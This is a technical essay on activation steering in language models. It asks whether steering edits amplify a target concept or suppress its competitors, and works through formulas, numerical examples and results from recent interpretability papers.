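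Rotation can also either overwrite or shift an activation. Vu and Nguyen's formula sets that part of every activation to the same chosen angle. If we choose 90° from u in the example, the results are (0, 5), (0, 4) and roughly (0, 4.1). This removes the concept's component, as ablation does, but keeps the lengths unchanged. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) instead turn every activation by the same amount. A turn of about 37° also takes (3, 4) to (0, 5), but it takes (0, 4) to (−2.4, 3.2) and (−1, 4) to (−3.2, 2.6). Like subtraction, it pushes activations that never expressed the concept away from u.

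Vu and Nguyen's formula, as printed, preserves an activation's length, although Dang and Ngo say it does not. The formula leaves the part outside the plane unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside, so by Pythagoras's theorem the whole activation keeps its length too. The real difference is whether a formula sets the angle or adds to it.

Rotation can also have a gate. Vu and Nguyen describe a version that rotates an activation only if its component along the concept's direction is positive. Fraser and Wielopolski define a similar edit for their colour networks. It turns an activation away from red only if the activation is close enough to red.

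### Editing many directions at once

A concept may not fit on a single line. The natural extension of ablation is to remove the components along several perpendicular directions, one after another:

h′ = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − (h·u₂)u₂ − …

Research on concept erasure mostly works this way. It aims to make an attribute, such as a person's gender, impossible to recover from the activation, which is stricter than steering's aim of changing the output. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes the main methods. One, INLP, trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats with a new classifier. Another, LEACE, needs only one step, and guarantees that no linear classifier (one that relies on a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) can recover the attribute.

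A more flexible classifier might still recover the attribute. Suppose that text with the attribute produces the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while text without it produces (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference in means gives no direction to remove. But a classifier can recover the attribute by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign. Additive steering would fail here too, since the steering vector would be zero.

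Simai and colleagues try to close this gap with two networks. One turns the activation into a code that should contain nothing about the attribute, and the other reconstructs the activation from the code plus a label for the attribute. Keeping just the code erases the attribute, and reconstructing with a different label changes its value. Their proof that this erases everything about the attribute applies only if training succeeds perfectly, which it won't in practice. The method is still a useful example because it removes the old value before writing in the new one, so suppression and amplification are separate steps.

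Conceptors are a softer kind of many-dimensional edit. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, collect activations for a concept and find the perpendicular directions along which they are largest. The conceptor then multiplies an activation's component along each direction by

γ = σ / (σ + t)

where σ is the average squared size of the concept's activations along that direction and t is a small constant. If t is 0.01, the factor is 0.99 for a direction with σ = 1, 0.5 for one with σ = 0.01, and about 0.01 for one with σ = 0.0001. The conceptor therefore keeps the directions that the concept uses heavily and shrinks the rest. To remove the concept instead, one multiplies by 1 − γ, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call NOT.

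None of these factors is above 1, so a conceptor steers towards a concept by weakening everything else, and does not strengthen the concept itself unless something rescales the result. Of all the operations here, it comes closest to suppressing distractors in general, without anyone having to specify them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that conceptors matched or beat additive steering at layers where the concept used many directions, and that 13% of conceptor outputs were degenerate, compared with 58% for the additive methods. Suppression could explain these results, but so could the fact that conceptors use more directions than a single vector does.

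Multiplying an activation by a conceptor can preserve or remove sentiment, but it has no built-in way to prefer positive over negative, because it treats an activation and its exact opposite in the same way. The paper's conceptors pool both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment. On two Gemma models, the ten largest directions of the pooled activations contained at least 95% of the usual steering vector for sentiment, compared with about 10% for either end alone. The paper plays down the limitation and concludes that a conceptor can achieve any effect that additive steering can, which doesn't seem right for a plain multiplication.

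### The vector is already a subtraction

The direction u usually comes from a steering vector v, which is the difference between two means.

Two results support adding the difference of means. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the two halves of every contrasting pair differ by the same vector. Averaging the differences then recovers that vector exactly. A common alternative, which looks for the direction along which the differences vary most, gives no answer because they do not vary. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that, among edits that multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector, adding the difference of means makes the means match with the smallest squared change.

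These results do not guarantee that the edit suits individual activations. If text with the behaviour averages (3, 4) and text without it averages (0, 4), then v is (3, 0), and subtracting v is the same as subtracting 3u in the table. This moves the average activation with the behaviour to (0, 4), the average without it. But it shifts every other activation by the same amount, so an activation that was already at (0, 4) ends up at (−3, 4).

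The definition also means that whoever chooses the negative examples decides what the vector subtracts. In a 2023 blog post, ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, explains this by treating a mean activation as a sum of parts. The mean for a set of sports stories contains something for sports, something for stories, and a large offset that all activations share. Different subtractions leave different parts:

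| Mean activation for | Minus the mean for | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Sports stories | Nothing | Sports + stories + offset |
| Sports stories | General text | Sports + stories |
| Sports stories | Stories of many genres | Sports |
| Fantasy stories | Sports stories | Fantasy − sports |

Subtracting the mean for general text is called mean-centring, and subtracting some other chosen text is called counterbalanced subtraction.

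The offset is large enough to hide the differences between genres. ojorgensen averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over stories from each of three genres and looked up which tokens each average pointed towards most strongly. Before centring, the lists for fantasy, science fiction and sports were almost identical, with words like "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, fantasy gave "Elven" and "enchantment", and science fiction gave "cosmic" and "interstellar". The sports list was still rather vague ("swirling", "clenched"), but subtracting the average over stories of many genres instead gave "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". ojorgensen describes these results as anecdotal.

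*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) tested the idea more systematically and found that centring improved steering, though not at every layer of GPT-J. Centring is practical because it doesn't require an opposite concept, which is hard to think of for something like fantasy. It only requires an average over ordinary text, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) computed one from just 200 samples.

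Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" cancels the offset the two prompts share and leaves love minus hate. If hate is exactly the opposite of love in the model's activations, adding love is the same as subtracting hate, and it makes no sense to ask whether the edit amplifies love or suppresses hate. If the two lie along different axes, the edit does both.

The fantasy and sports vectors are a clearer case of doing both, since sports isn't the opposite of fantasy. ojorgensen gave GPT-2 Small a prompt about a boy kicking a football. Normally the model continued with a trip to the gym. With "fantasy minus sports" added, the boy went to a lake and met a magical creature. We can't tell from one example whether adding fantasy alone would have been enough. But results for "the fantasy vector" are hard to interpret unless we know the negative examples, because a vector made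 from fantasy minus general text would not have targeted sports in particular.

Poorly chosen negative examples can also put a distractor into the vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores outputs from 0 to 2. They built each vector by subtracting the average over all the concepts, using either examples with a natural mix of topics or examples of which about 90% came from one topic. The average score was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed examples. In the skewed case, the cosine between the vector and the topic's direction was 0.849, so the vector pointed mostly toward the topic. If the vector had length 1, its component perpendicular to the topic's direction would have a length of only about 0.53.

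When the researchers removed the topic's direction from the vector by hand, the score recovered to 0.583. They also tested an automatic filter that doesn't require knowing the topic. It ranks directions by the size of the target concept's activations along them, minus a multiple of the size of the other concepts' activations, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along the top-ranked directions. This brought the score to 0.543 and the cosine down to 0.071.

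Removing a distractor made steering work better, but the distractor was in the vector, not in the prompt. The researchers filter the vector once, when they build it, and the model then adds the result to every activation as usual. The filter stops the edit from introducing a new competitor but does nothing about competitors that the prompt brings in, so the improvement doesn't clearly support the suppression account.

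## Does strengthening a target already weaken its competitors?

If strengthening a target always weakened its competitors too, amplification and suppression might be two names for one edit, and no experiment could favour either account. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Steering affects what a model writes only through the probabilities of the next token.
2. These probabilities add up to one, so the target can gain only what other tokens lose.
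3. Inside the model, each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before reading it, so a stronger target leaves less room for everything else there too.
4. Strengthening the target is therefore the same as weakening its competitors.

The first three steps are roughly right, but the conclusion follows only if suppression weakens every competitor equally. Weakening only one competitor has a different effect on the output.

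### Raising one logit or lowering the others

Suppose a model chooses between three tokens. The target has a logit of 1, a strong competitor has 2 and a weak competitor has 0. These are the probabilities before and after some simple edits:

| Edit to the logits | Target | Strong competitor | Weak competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Add 2 to the target | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
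| Subtract 2 from both competitors | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Subtract 2 from the strong competitor only | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

Adding 2 to the target's logit gives exactly the same probabilities as subtracting 2 from both competitors' logits, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logits are 3, 2 and 0 after the first edit and 1, 0 and −2 after the second, but this doesn't distinguish amplification from suppression, because a model's training depends only on the probabilities and so leaves the logits' zero point arbitrary. For this reason, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the average logit before comparing runs. Here that gives 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67 for both edits.

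The strong competitor stays 7.4 times as likely as the weak one however much we add to the target's logit. Subtracting 2 from the strong competitor's logit alone makes the two equally likely and raises the target's probability to 0.576. Adding about 1.43 to the target's logit would also bring the target to 0.576, but would leave the competitors at 0.373 and 0.051. Someone who recorded only the target's probability could not tell these two edits apart.

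When there are only two possible answers, raising one is the same as lowering the other, and there is no ratio between competitors to check. This limits what we can learn from an otherwise impressive result in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats steering as changing how strongly the model believes in a concept before it reads the prompt. On this account, steering shifts the concept's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence) by an amount that depends on the steering strength and not on the prompt. Examples in the prompt then shift the log-odds further.

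They tested this mainly by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of, for instance, a psychopath, after up to 128 example answers. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. But the answers were "Yes" or "No", so the result fits a boost to the persona's answer and a penalty on the other answer equally well. (One further task had three possible labels, which could in principle separate the two.)

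### The same thing happens inside the model

Most transformers normalise an activation before a layer receives it. A common method divides each number in the activation by the root mean square of them all. If an activation has just two numbers, 3 for the context and 1 for the target, their root mean square is √((9 + 1)/2), or 2.24, so the layer receives 1.34 for the context and 0.45 for the target. Adding 4 to the target changes the activation to (3, 5) and the root mean square to 4.12, so the layer now receives 0.73 for the context and 1.21 for the target. Strengthening the target has nearly halved the context's value without subtracting anything from it directly.

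The brain seems to do something similar when it divides each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours. Both divisions weaken all competitors in the same proportion. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this a "zero-sum dynamic", because a larger contribution from one part of the model scales down the contributions of all the others. If steering weakens one competitor more than another, the extra weakening has to come from the vector or from later layers that respond disproportionately to the change. A layer that doesn't respond to values below 1, for instance, would stop responding to the context in this example, but not to a competitor that remained above 1.

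Conversely, removing the context from (3, 1) raises the target's normalised value from 0.45 to 1.41. Rushing and Nanda observed this effect in real models when they disabled single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. The rest of the model often made up for part of the loss, and normalisation alone may have accounted for 30% of this "self-repair". They also examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most directly to the right answer. In 91% of these cases, disabling the head reduced the number that normalisation divides by.

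Even a small rescaling matters, because it applies to the whole logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If disabling the head scales everything up by 2%, the logit regains about 0.3 of the 0.5 it lost. But the rescaling also raises any competing logits above zero, so it doesn't favour the target in particular.

Even when suppression is uniform, normalisation makes the two edits equivalent only as input to the next layer. Shrinking the context from 3 to 0.6 would give (0.6, 1), which points in the same direction as (3, 5), so the next layer receives the same input after either edit. But it adds its output to the activation as it was before normalisation. If it adds 1 to the context, the activations become (1.6, 1) and (4, 5). The context is again stronger than the target after the suppressive edit, but still weaker after the amplifying one. If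 real models behave like this, later layers should more easily undo an edit that shrinks an activation than one that enlarges it.

### Does the length of an activation matter?

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated an activation's length from its angle to a concept's direction. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Scaling every activation to the same length made little difference to how well simple classifiers recognised these concepts, and classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. So almost all the information about the target is in the angle.

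Aparin and Gaintseva then compared two ways of bringing every activation to the same angle with the steering vector. One adds enough of the vector to reach that angle and lets the activation grow. The other rotates the activation and keeps its length the same. Suppose the activation starts perpendicular to the concept, and the goal is a cosine of 0.7. Addition makes the activation 40% longer and leaves everything perpendicular to the concept unchanged. Because rotation keeps the length fixed, it shrinks the perpendicular part by 29%. They don't describe it this way, but addition amplifies the target, while rotation also suppresses everything else uniformly.

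At high strengths, rotation raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) much more than addition did, and lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test more, so the angle is not all that matters. Letting the rotated activation grow by 20% improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed performance on the steering tasks by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. This was the largest increase tested, so the best length might be greater still.

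This suggests that shrinking everything else does more harm than adding the target, even when the next layer computes the same thing in both cases. Aparin and Gaintseva's explanation is that a strong concept at a fixed length crowds out other information. Another possible explanation is that later layers' additions distort a shorter activation more. But in another comparison, where Aparin and Gaintseva added the same amount of the vector to every activation, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. It is unclear why length mattered in only one of these comparisons. They also steered each model at only one layer, three quarters of the way through.

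### A theory of steering strength

Unlike softmax and normalisation, a steering vector can single out a competitor to weaken. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of how this happens, by working out what steering does to every token's probability in a simplified model.

The vocabulary in their model divides into separate concepts. For example, nine tokens might be split into three lowercase letters, three uppercase letters and three Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from one concept only, and a token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the context. The model stores a freely chosen activation for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no further layers and no normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's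 probabilities match those in the data.

In this model, steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new p(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the negative examples. M is positive for every token in the target concept, negative for tokens in any concept that appears among the negative examples, and zero for the rest. So the vector boosts the target and penalises the concepts in the negative examples.

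To see what this implies, suppose that a context gives 80% of the probability to its own concept and 10% to each of the other two. We steer an uppercase context towards lowercase letters with a strength of 1, using different negative examples:

| Negative examples | Lowercase (target) | Uppercase | Greek | Uppercase ÷ Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 8 |
| Half uppercase, half Greek | 0.715 | 0.253 | 0.032 | 8 |
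| All uppercase | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |
| All Greek | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.008 | 64 |

With mixed negative examples, the vector suppresses both competitors equally, which produces the same output as boosting lowercase letters alone. With only uppercase negatives, it suppresses uppercase letters in particular, and no boost to the target could produce the same result. With only Greek negatives, it suppresses a competitor that was hardly active, so it works much less well. In this model, whether steering suppresses selectively depends on the negative examples, even though the operation is always addition.

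### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The theory also shows why the probability of one target token is a poor measure of what steering does. As α grows, a token gains probability while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering shifts probability toward tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising. Most tokens eventually fall below it and start to lose probability.

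For example, let "happy" have an M of 2 and a probability of 0.05, "ecstatic" an M of 3 and a probability of 0.01, and everything else an M of 0:

| Steering strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

"Happy" becomes less likely at a steering strength of 3, even though joy tokens together have almost all the probability. It loses probability to another target token, not to a distractor. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely as the strength increases, and only those with the lowest M keep becoming less likely.

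If an off-target token's probability peaks, it does so before the target tokens' probabilities do, because the off-target token's M is zero or negative and the rising average of M passes it first. The off-target tokens in this example all share the lowest M, so they lose probability at every strength and have no peak.

The probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. If F is that probability, it changes at the rate

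dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (average M of target tokens − average M of other tokens)

The factor F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1, so the curve starts slowly, steepens, then levels off. The curve always rises because target tokens have positive M and the others don't. At a given F, its slope depends only on the gap between the average M of the target tokens and the average M of the others. Raising M for the target tokens has the same effect as lowering it by the same amount for all the others, so an S-shaped curve is no evidence for either account.

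In this model, steering also increases the average prediction error. For small strengths, the increase grows with the square of α, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. The increase is larger when M varies more among the tokens the model would normally produce.

At very large strengths, the simplified model, which has no normalisation, puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest M. Real transformers behave differently. The steering vector stays in the residual stream as later layers add to it, and normalisation limits how much they can add, so the vector outweighs everything else as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach those the model would give if the final activation were just the steering vector. Strong amplification therefore suppresses the user's question as well as the distractors. In the two-number example, adding 100 to the target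 instead of 4 leaves the context with a normalised value of 0.04.

### How well the theory fits real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They built each vector from 500 positive texts and a set of negative texts. The negative texts either expressed the opposite of the concept or were whatever the model wrote from an empty prompt.

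Individual tokens rose and fell in all the models, most clearly when steering in the middle layers or later. But the graphs are weak evidence on whether competitors peak first, because they mostly show the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200, and in the middle layers these were mainly words related to the target. The tokens that dominated at high strengths also generally didn't have the most extreme M in the middle layers, although they did at the last layer. This difference makes sense because the simplified model has no later layers to change the result, but it means we can't be sure that the negative examples determine what a vector suppresses at the layers where people usually steer.

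For whole concepts, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but were more erratic for early layers, for Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. Some rose, dipped and rose again. In a small Gemma model steered towards evil, the early bump appeared largely because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of it.

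The predictions about damage were the most accurate. On a million tokens of web text, the model's prediction error was lowest near zero steering strength, rose in both directions and levelled off at large strengths. None of these experiments tested whether the vector suppressed some competitors more than others.

### Which measurements could separate the accounts?

It helps to have a bystander, a token that is neither the target nor the competitor that the edit might suppress. In the example with three logits, the weak competitor can play this part:

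| Measurement | Before | Add 2 to the target | Subtract 2 from the strong competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's logit minus strong competitor's | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target's probability | 0.245 | 0.705 | 0.576 |
| Target's probability ÷ bystander's | 2.7 | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| Strong competitor's probability ÷ bystander's | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |

Relative to the bystander's logit, amplification raises the target's and selective suppression lowers the competitor's. The difference between the target's logit and the competitor's, a common measure of steering, is the same in both cases. The target's probability differs here only because the two edits aren't equally effective, and changing their strengths would remove the difference. A single bystander could happen to be related to the target or the competitor, so using many would be safer. The early experiment with a "weddings" vector did something like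 this by comparing tokens across the vocabulary, and its result looked more like amplification than selective suppression.

Two measures from *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) could also help distinguish amplifying a target from suppressing a competitor. Both use a pair of matching answers, one expressing the target and the other its opposite. "Preference" is the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than something else, which Xu and colleagues treat as a measure of whether the model can still do the task. If we treat the target and the strong competitor as the two answers, both edits in the table raise preference from −1 to 1. But adding to the target raises utility from 2.31 to 3.31, and subtracting from the competitor lowers it to 1.31.

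In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, weak steering changed preference roughly in proportion to its strength, and utility stayed near its maximum. The total probability of the two answers therefore hardly changed, so one gained about as much as the other lost. Stronger steering in either direction lowered utility, whereas a pure boost to the target would have raised it. Steering could have suppressed the opposite answer, or it could have damaged the model, which is their explanation. The target answer's own probability would help distinguish the two, since damage should lower it too. Their formula fits the results closely, but as written it has nine adjustable numbers for the preference curve, so the close fit is not strong support for their explanation.

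A measure of overall change is less useful. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained edits to widen the gap between a correct and a wrong answer while changing the full set of probabilities as little as possible. Such a measure can detect unwanted effects on bystanders, but it mixes them with the intended change in the two answers. The edits only multiply existing activations, so they can only strengthen, weaken or reverse them. In one example, GPT-2-XL had to choose between two names, and the trained edit strengthened the correct name in layers 15 to 20 and also weakened activations at the other name. So a single edit can both amplify and selectively suppress, and a measure that forces a choice between the two would not capture this.

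Measuring the output also can't fully settle what happens inside the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to an activation have almost no effect on the logits, so adding them to a steering vector gives a different vector that does nearly the same thing. They tested five traits, such as politeness, on two models. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the vector changed the trait's score by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also found two sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had similar effects. The effects could also be similar because neither vector changed sentiment much, so the mathematical argument is more convincing than this example.

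Researchers could test whether normalisation weakens a competitor by adapting a control from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study that tries to identify which attention heads in GPT-2 small take over when others are removed. The control records the numbers that normalisation uses in an ordinary run and reuses them after the heads are removed. Freezing the scale in this way raised the study's score for identifying the replacement heads from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so rescaling had not created the signal used to find them. In a steering experiment, any loss to a competitor that remained with the scale frozen would have to come from the vector or from the later layers' response to it. The control would work best at low steering strengths, because without normalisation a large vector gives later layers far bigger inputs than any they saw in training.

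## Is removing a concept easier than bringing one in?

If strengthening a target were always the same as weakening its competitors, removing a concept should be about as easy as bringing one in. The maze network results don't show which is easier in general, because one vector worked only when subtracted and the other only when added. In a large experiment on a language model, removal appeared much easier, though part of the difference came from how the researchers measured it. At least one behaviour is easier to bring in than to remove.

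### Swapping one answer for another

The small language model Gemma-2-2B is most likely to continue the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) made 44,596 attempts to swap answers like this for the answers to other questions.

They used a cross-layer transcoder rather than steering vectors built from contrasting prompts. This second network approximates the model's feedforward steps with about 2.5 million "features". Each feature is inactive on most text and ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as Texas. When active, it adds its own vector to the residual stream, so turning a feature up or down is a form of steering.

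A swap works like this:

1. Trace which features influenced the model's answer to the original question, and do the same for a question that has the wanted answer.
2. Run these features on a few related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and group them by what they respond to.
3. Multiply the contributions of the old answer's features by −2 and those of the new answer's features by 20, and add both to the residual stream while the model works on the original question.
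4. Let the model write about ten tokens, and check whether the old answer has gone and the new one has appeared.

The questions asked for the capital of the state containing a given city (2,450 pairs of old and new answers), the author of the book in which a given character appears (90 pairs), the founder of the company that makes a given product (132 pairs) and the first name of the painter of a given painting (90 pairs). As a control, Birardi and Paulo repeated each swap with three random sets of features. Each random set had as many features in each layer as the chosen set, but none from a group that matched a relevant concept.

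| Question | Old answer gone, chosen features | Old answer gone, random features | New answer appears, chosen features | New answer appears, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Book authors | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

When the researchers picked the best groups and the best strength for each pair, the new answer appeared much more often: in 72.8% of swaps for capitals, 77.8% for authors, 41.7% for founders and 18.9% for painters. Random features never got above 7.6%, even with a similar search over strengths and the best of three sets. (The 4.6% for random features on capitals is odd, because the best of several attempts came to only 0.7%. Both are low enough that it hardly matters.)

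Birardi and Paulo conclude that disrupting most of the features that support an answer is enough to remove it, whatever those features represent. To bring in a new answer, in their view, the amplified features must represent that specific answer and make it more likely than any other word the model could write.

The table supports the claim about specificity well, but not the claim about coverage. The random features came from outside the groups that represent the old answer, so they should have covered little of what supports it. Yet on three of the four questions they removed the old answer more often than the chosen features did, which looks more like an effect of general disruption than of coverage.

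### Which features bring in a new answer?

The best evidence for specificity comes from a smaller experiment in which the wanted answer was always Austin and the original question was about one of the other 49 states. For each state, the researchers turned down the same features (about 1,250 on average) in every condition and varied only which features they turned up.

| Features turned up | Average number per attempt | States redirected to Austin |
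|---|---|---|
| Groups found by the automatic method | 96.5 | 40 of 49 |
| Groups chosen by a person | 4.0 | 38 of 49 |
| The 100 features with most influence on the answer | 100 | 6 of 49 |
| The 200 features with most influence on the answer | 200 | 1 of 49 |
| The person's features with their group labels shuffled | 3.4 | 0 of 49 |

Four well-chosen features did almost as well as a hundred from the automatic method, and far better than 200 chosen for their influence. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the researchers could try seven combinations of groups for each state but only one set of influential features. In an earlier version of the experiment, they used the group labels to try subsets of the influential features too. The top 200 then succeeded for 82% of states, the same as the automatic method. So leaving out the wrong features seems to matter more than finding rare ones.

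The wrong ones are mostly features of what the model reads. Each question involves three concepts, which in the first example are the city in the prompt (Dallas), the intermediate step (Texas) and the answer (Austin). These are the success rates when the researchers swapped only some of them, at the standard strength:

| Features swapped | Capitals | Authors | Founders | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
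| What the model reads | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Intermediate concept | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Answer | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate concept and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |

Birardi and Paulo report averages of 4.8% for what the model reads, 28.5% for the intermediate concept and 24.7% for the answer, but the figures in the table average 5.3%, 24.4% and 13.3%. Although the order is the same, the answer's features look much weaker, and the intermediate concept's lead depends heavily on the questions about books.

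Adding the character's features to a swap of book and author cut success from 66.7% to 5.6%. Excessive strength explains only part of this drop, because adjusting the strength for each pair raised success with all three groups to just 15.6%. Adding the character's features also means both turning down the old character and turning up the new one, so we can't tell which of these changes lowered success.

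Research on a similar kind of feature suggests that turning up the new character may be the problem. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens in the text, from output features, which make certain tokens more likely in the output. In two Gemma 2 models, few features did both. Input features were mostly in early layers and output features in later ones. Turning up an input feature for the word "primary" a little did not steer the model towards the word, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". By contrast, moderately turning up an output feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

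When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest effect on the output, the average number of concept-related tokens in a short text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This is slightly circular, because they measured a feature's effect by turning it up and checking whether related tokens became more likely. But they measured the effects on one neutral prompt and tested steering on 50 others, and keeping random features instead did not significantly change the average.

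These results narrow the amplification account. For amplification to work, the model must represent the target, and later layers must use that representation to choose words. Later layers may not use a feature this way even if it reliably detects the target.

### When the old answer comes back

Birardi and Paulo sort the swaps that failed into five kinds:

- **The edit is too strong.** A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma began with a fragment of computer code at a strength of 20, but succeeded at 5.
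- **Groups interfere with each other.** This is what happens when the features of what the model reads spoil an otherwise successful swap.
- **Noise hides the right answer.** The amplified features are correct, but their side effects swamp it. Lowering the strength sometimes helps, as it did for a swap from Indiana to Arkansas.
- **The new answer fades too soon.** Lowering the strength weakens the new answer before the text recovers, so no strength works.
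- **The features are not specific enough.** A swap to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", which is a city in Kansas but not the capital. No change of strength fixes this.

In some failures, the old answer also returned later in the text. One swap was meant to change the painter of *Girl with a Pearl Earring* from Johannes to Pablo, as if the question were about *Guernica*. The researchers turned down 88 features and turned up 195, but "Pablo" never rose above about 5%, and "Johannes" was back at about 50% by the third token. In a swap from Utah to Iowa, the new answer was ahead at the first token, but the model then went back to writing about Utah and never named Iowa's capital. Someone who checked only the first token would have counted this swap as a success.

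The old answer can return because the edit doesn't change the prompt, which the model can draw on again at every token. Something similar happens when steering adds an irrelevant topic. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off with phrases like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the user's question while the steering is still on. Of the five models tested, only this one, the largest, did so at substantial rates. Control experiments suggest that the interruption mostly depends on the off-topic text the model has already written, though this doesn't fully explain how it then stays on topic. Adding a topic is different from suppressing an answer, but in both cases the edit has to counteract the prompt repeatedly.

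Removal can also leave something close to the original concept. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports an experiment that suppressed either the features for a bat or the features for its context in an image generator. Suppressing the bat's own features tended to replace it with something related, so a baseball bat became a ball and the animal became a bird. Suppressing the context features usually kept the shape but removed what made it recognisable, leaving a plain wooden stick or an animal without wings. This second pattern appeared in 87.5% of 48 images with the context features suppressed, and in 27.1% with the bat's own features suppressed. Removing every trace of a bat required both edits.

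In the same model, switching from one concept to another required changing both the features that were present and those that suppressed the alternative. If language models work similarly, some attempts to bring in a concept will fail because other features are suppressing it, and amplifying the concept more strongly may work less well than removing that suppression. That would favour the suppression account, but the evidence comes from a different kind of model.

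### Is easy removal only breakage?

A sceptic could object that the swaps show only how easy it is to break a language model. This is a strong objection, first because of how the swaps are scored. Removal counts as a success if the model writes anything except the old answer, while bringing in an answer requires the model to write that particular one. An edit that made the model name one of the 50 state capitals at random would remove the old answer 98% of the time and produce the right new answer 2% of the time. We should therefore expect a large gap between the two rates from an edit that does nothing specific.

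Damage to the model also lowers the score for bringing a concept in more than the score for removing one. In 30 runs on state capitals, Birardi and Paulo measured how far the edit had moved the next-token probabilities from their usual values. No swap succeeded when this distance, measured as KL divergence, exceeded 12, although an edit that large could easily have removed the old answer.

The edit also did more than remove a concept. Every swap amplified other features by a factor of 20 at the same time, which could have displaced the old answer on its own. The factor of −2 reverses a feature's contribution, although the paper describes it as driving the contribution to near zero. The method adds this multiple to a residual stream that already contains the contribution once, so if a feature normally contributes 3, adding −6 leaves −3. This is closer to a strong subtraction than to ablation.

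For these reasons, the suppression rates are weak evidence of how easily a concept can be removed cleanly. Two studies with better controls suggest that both removal and breakage can be specific.

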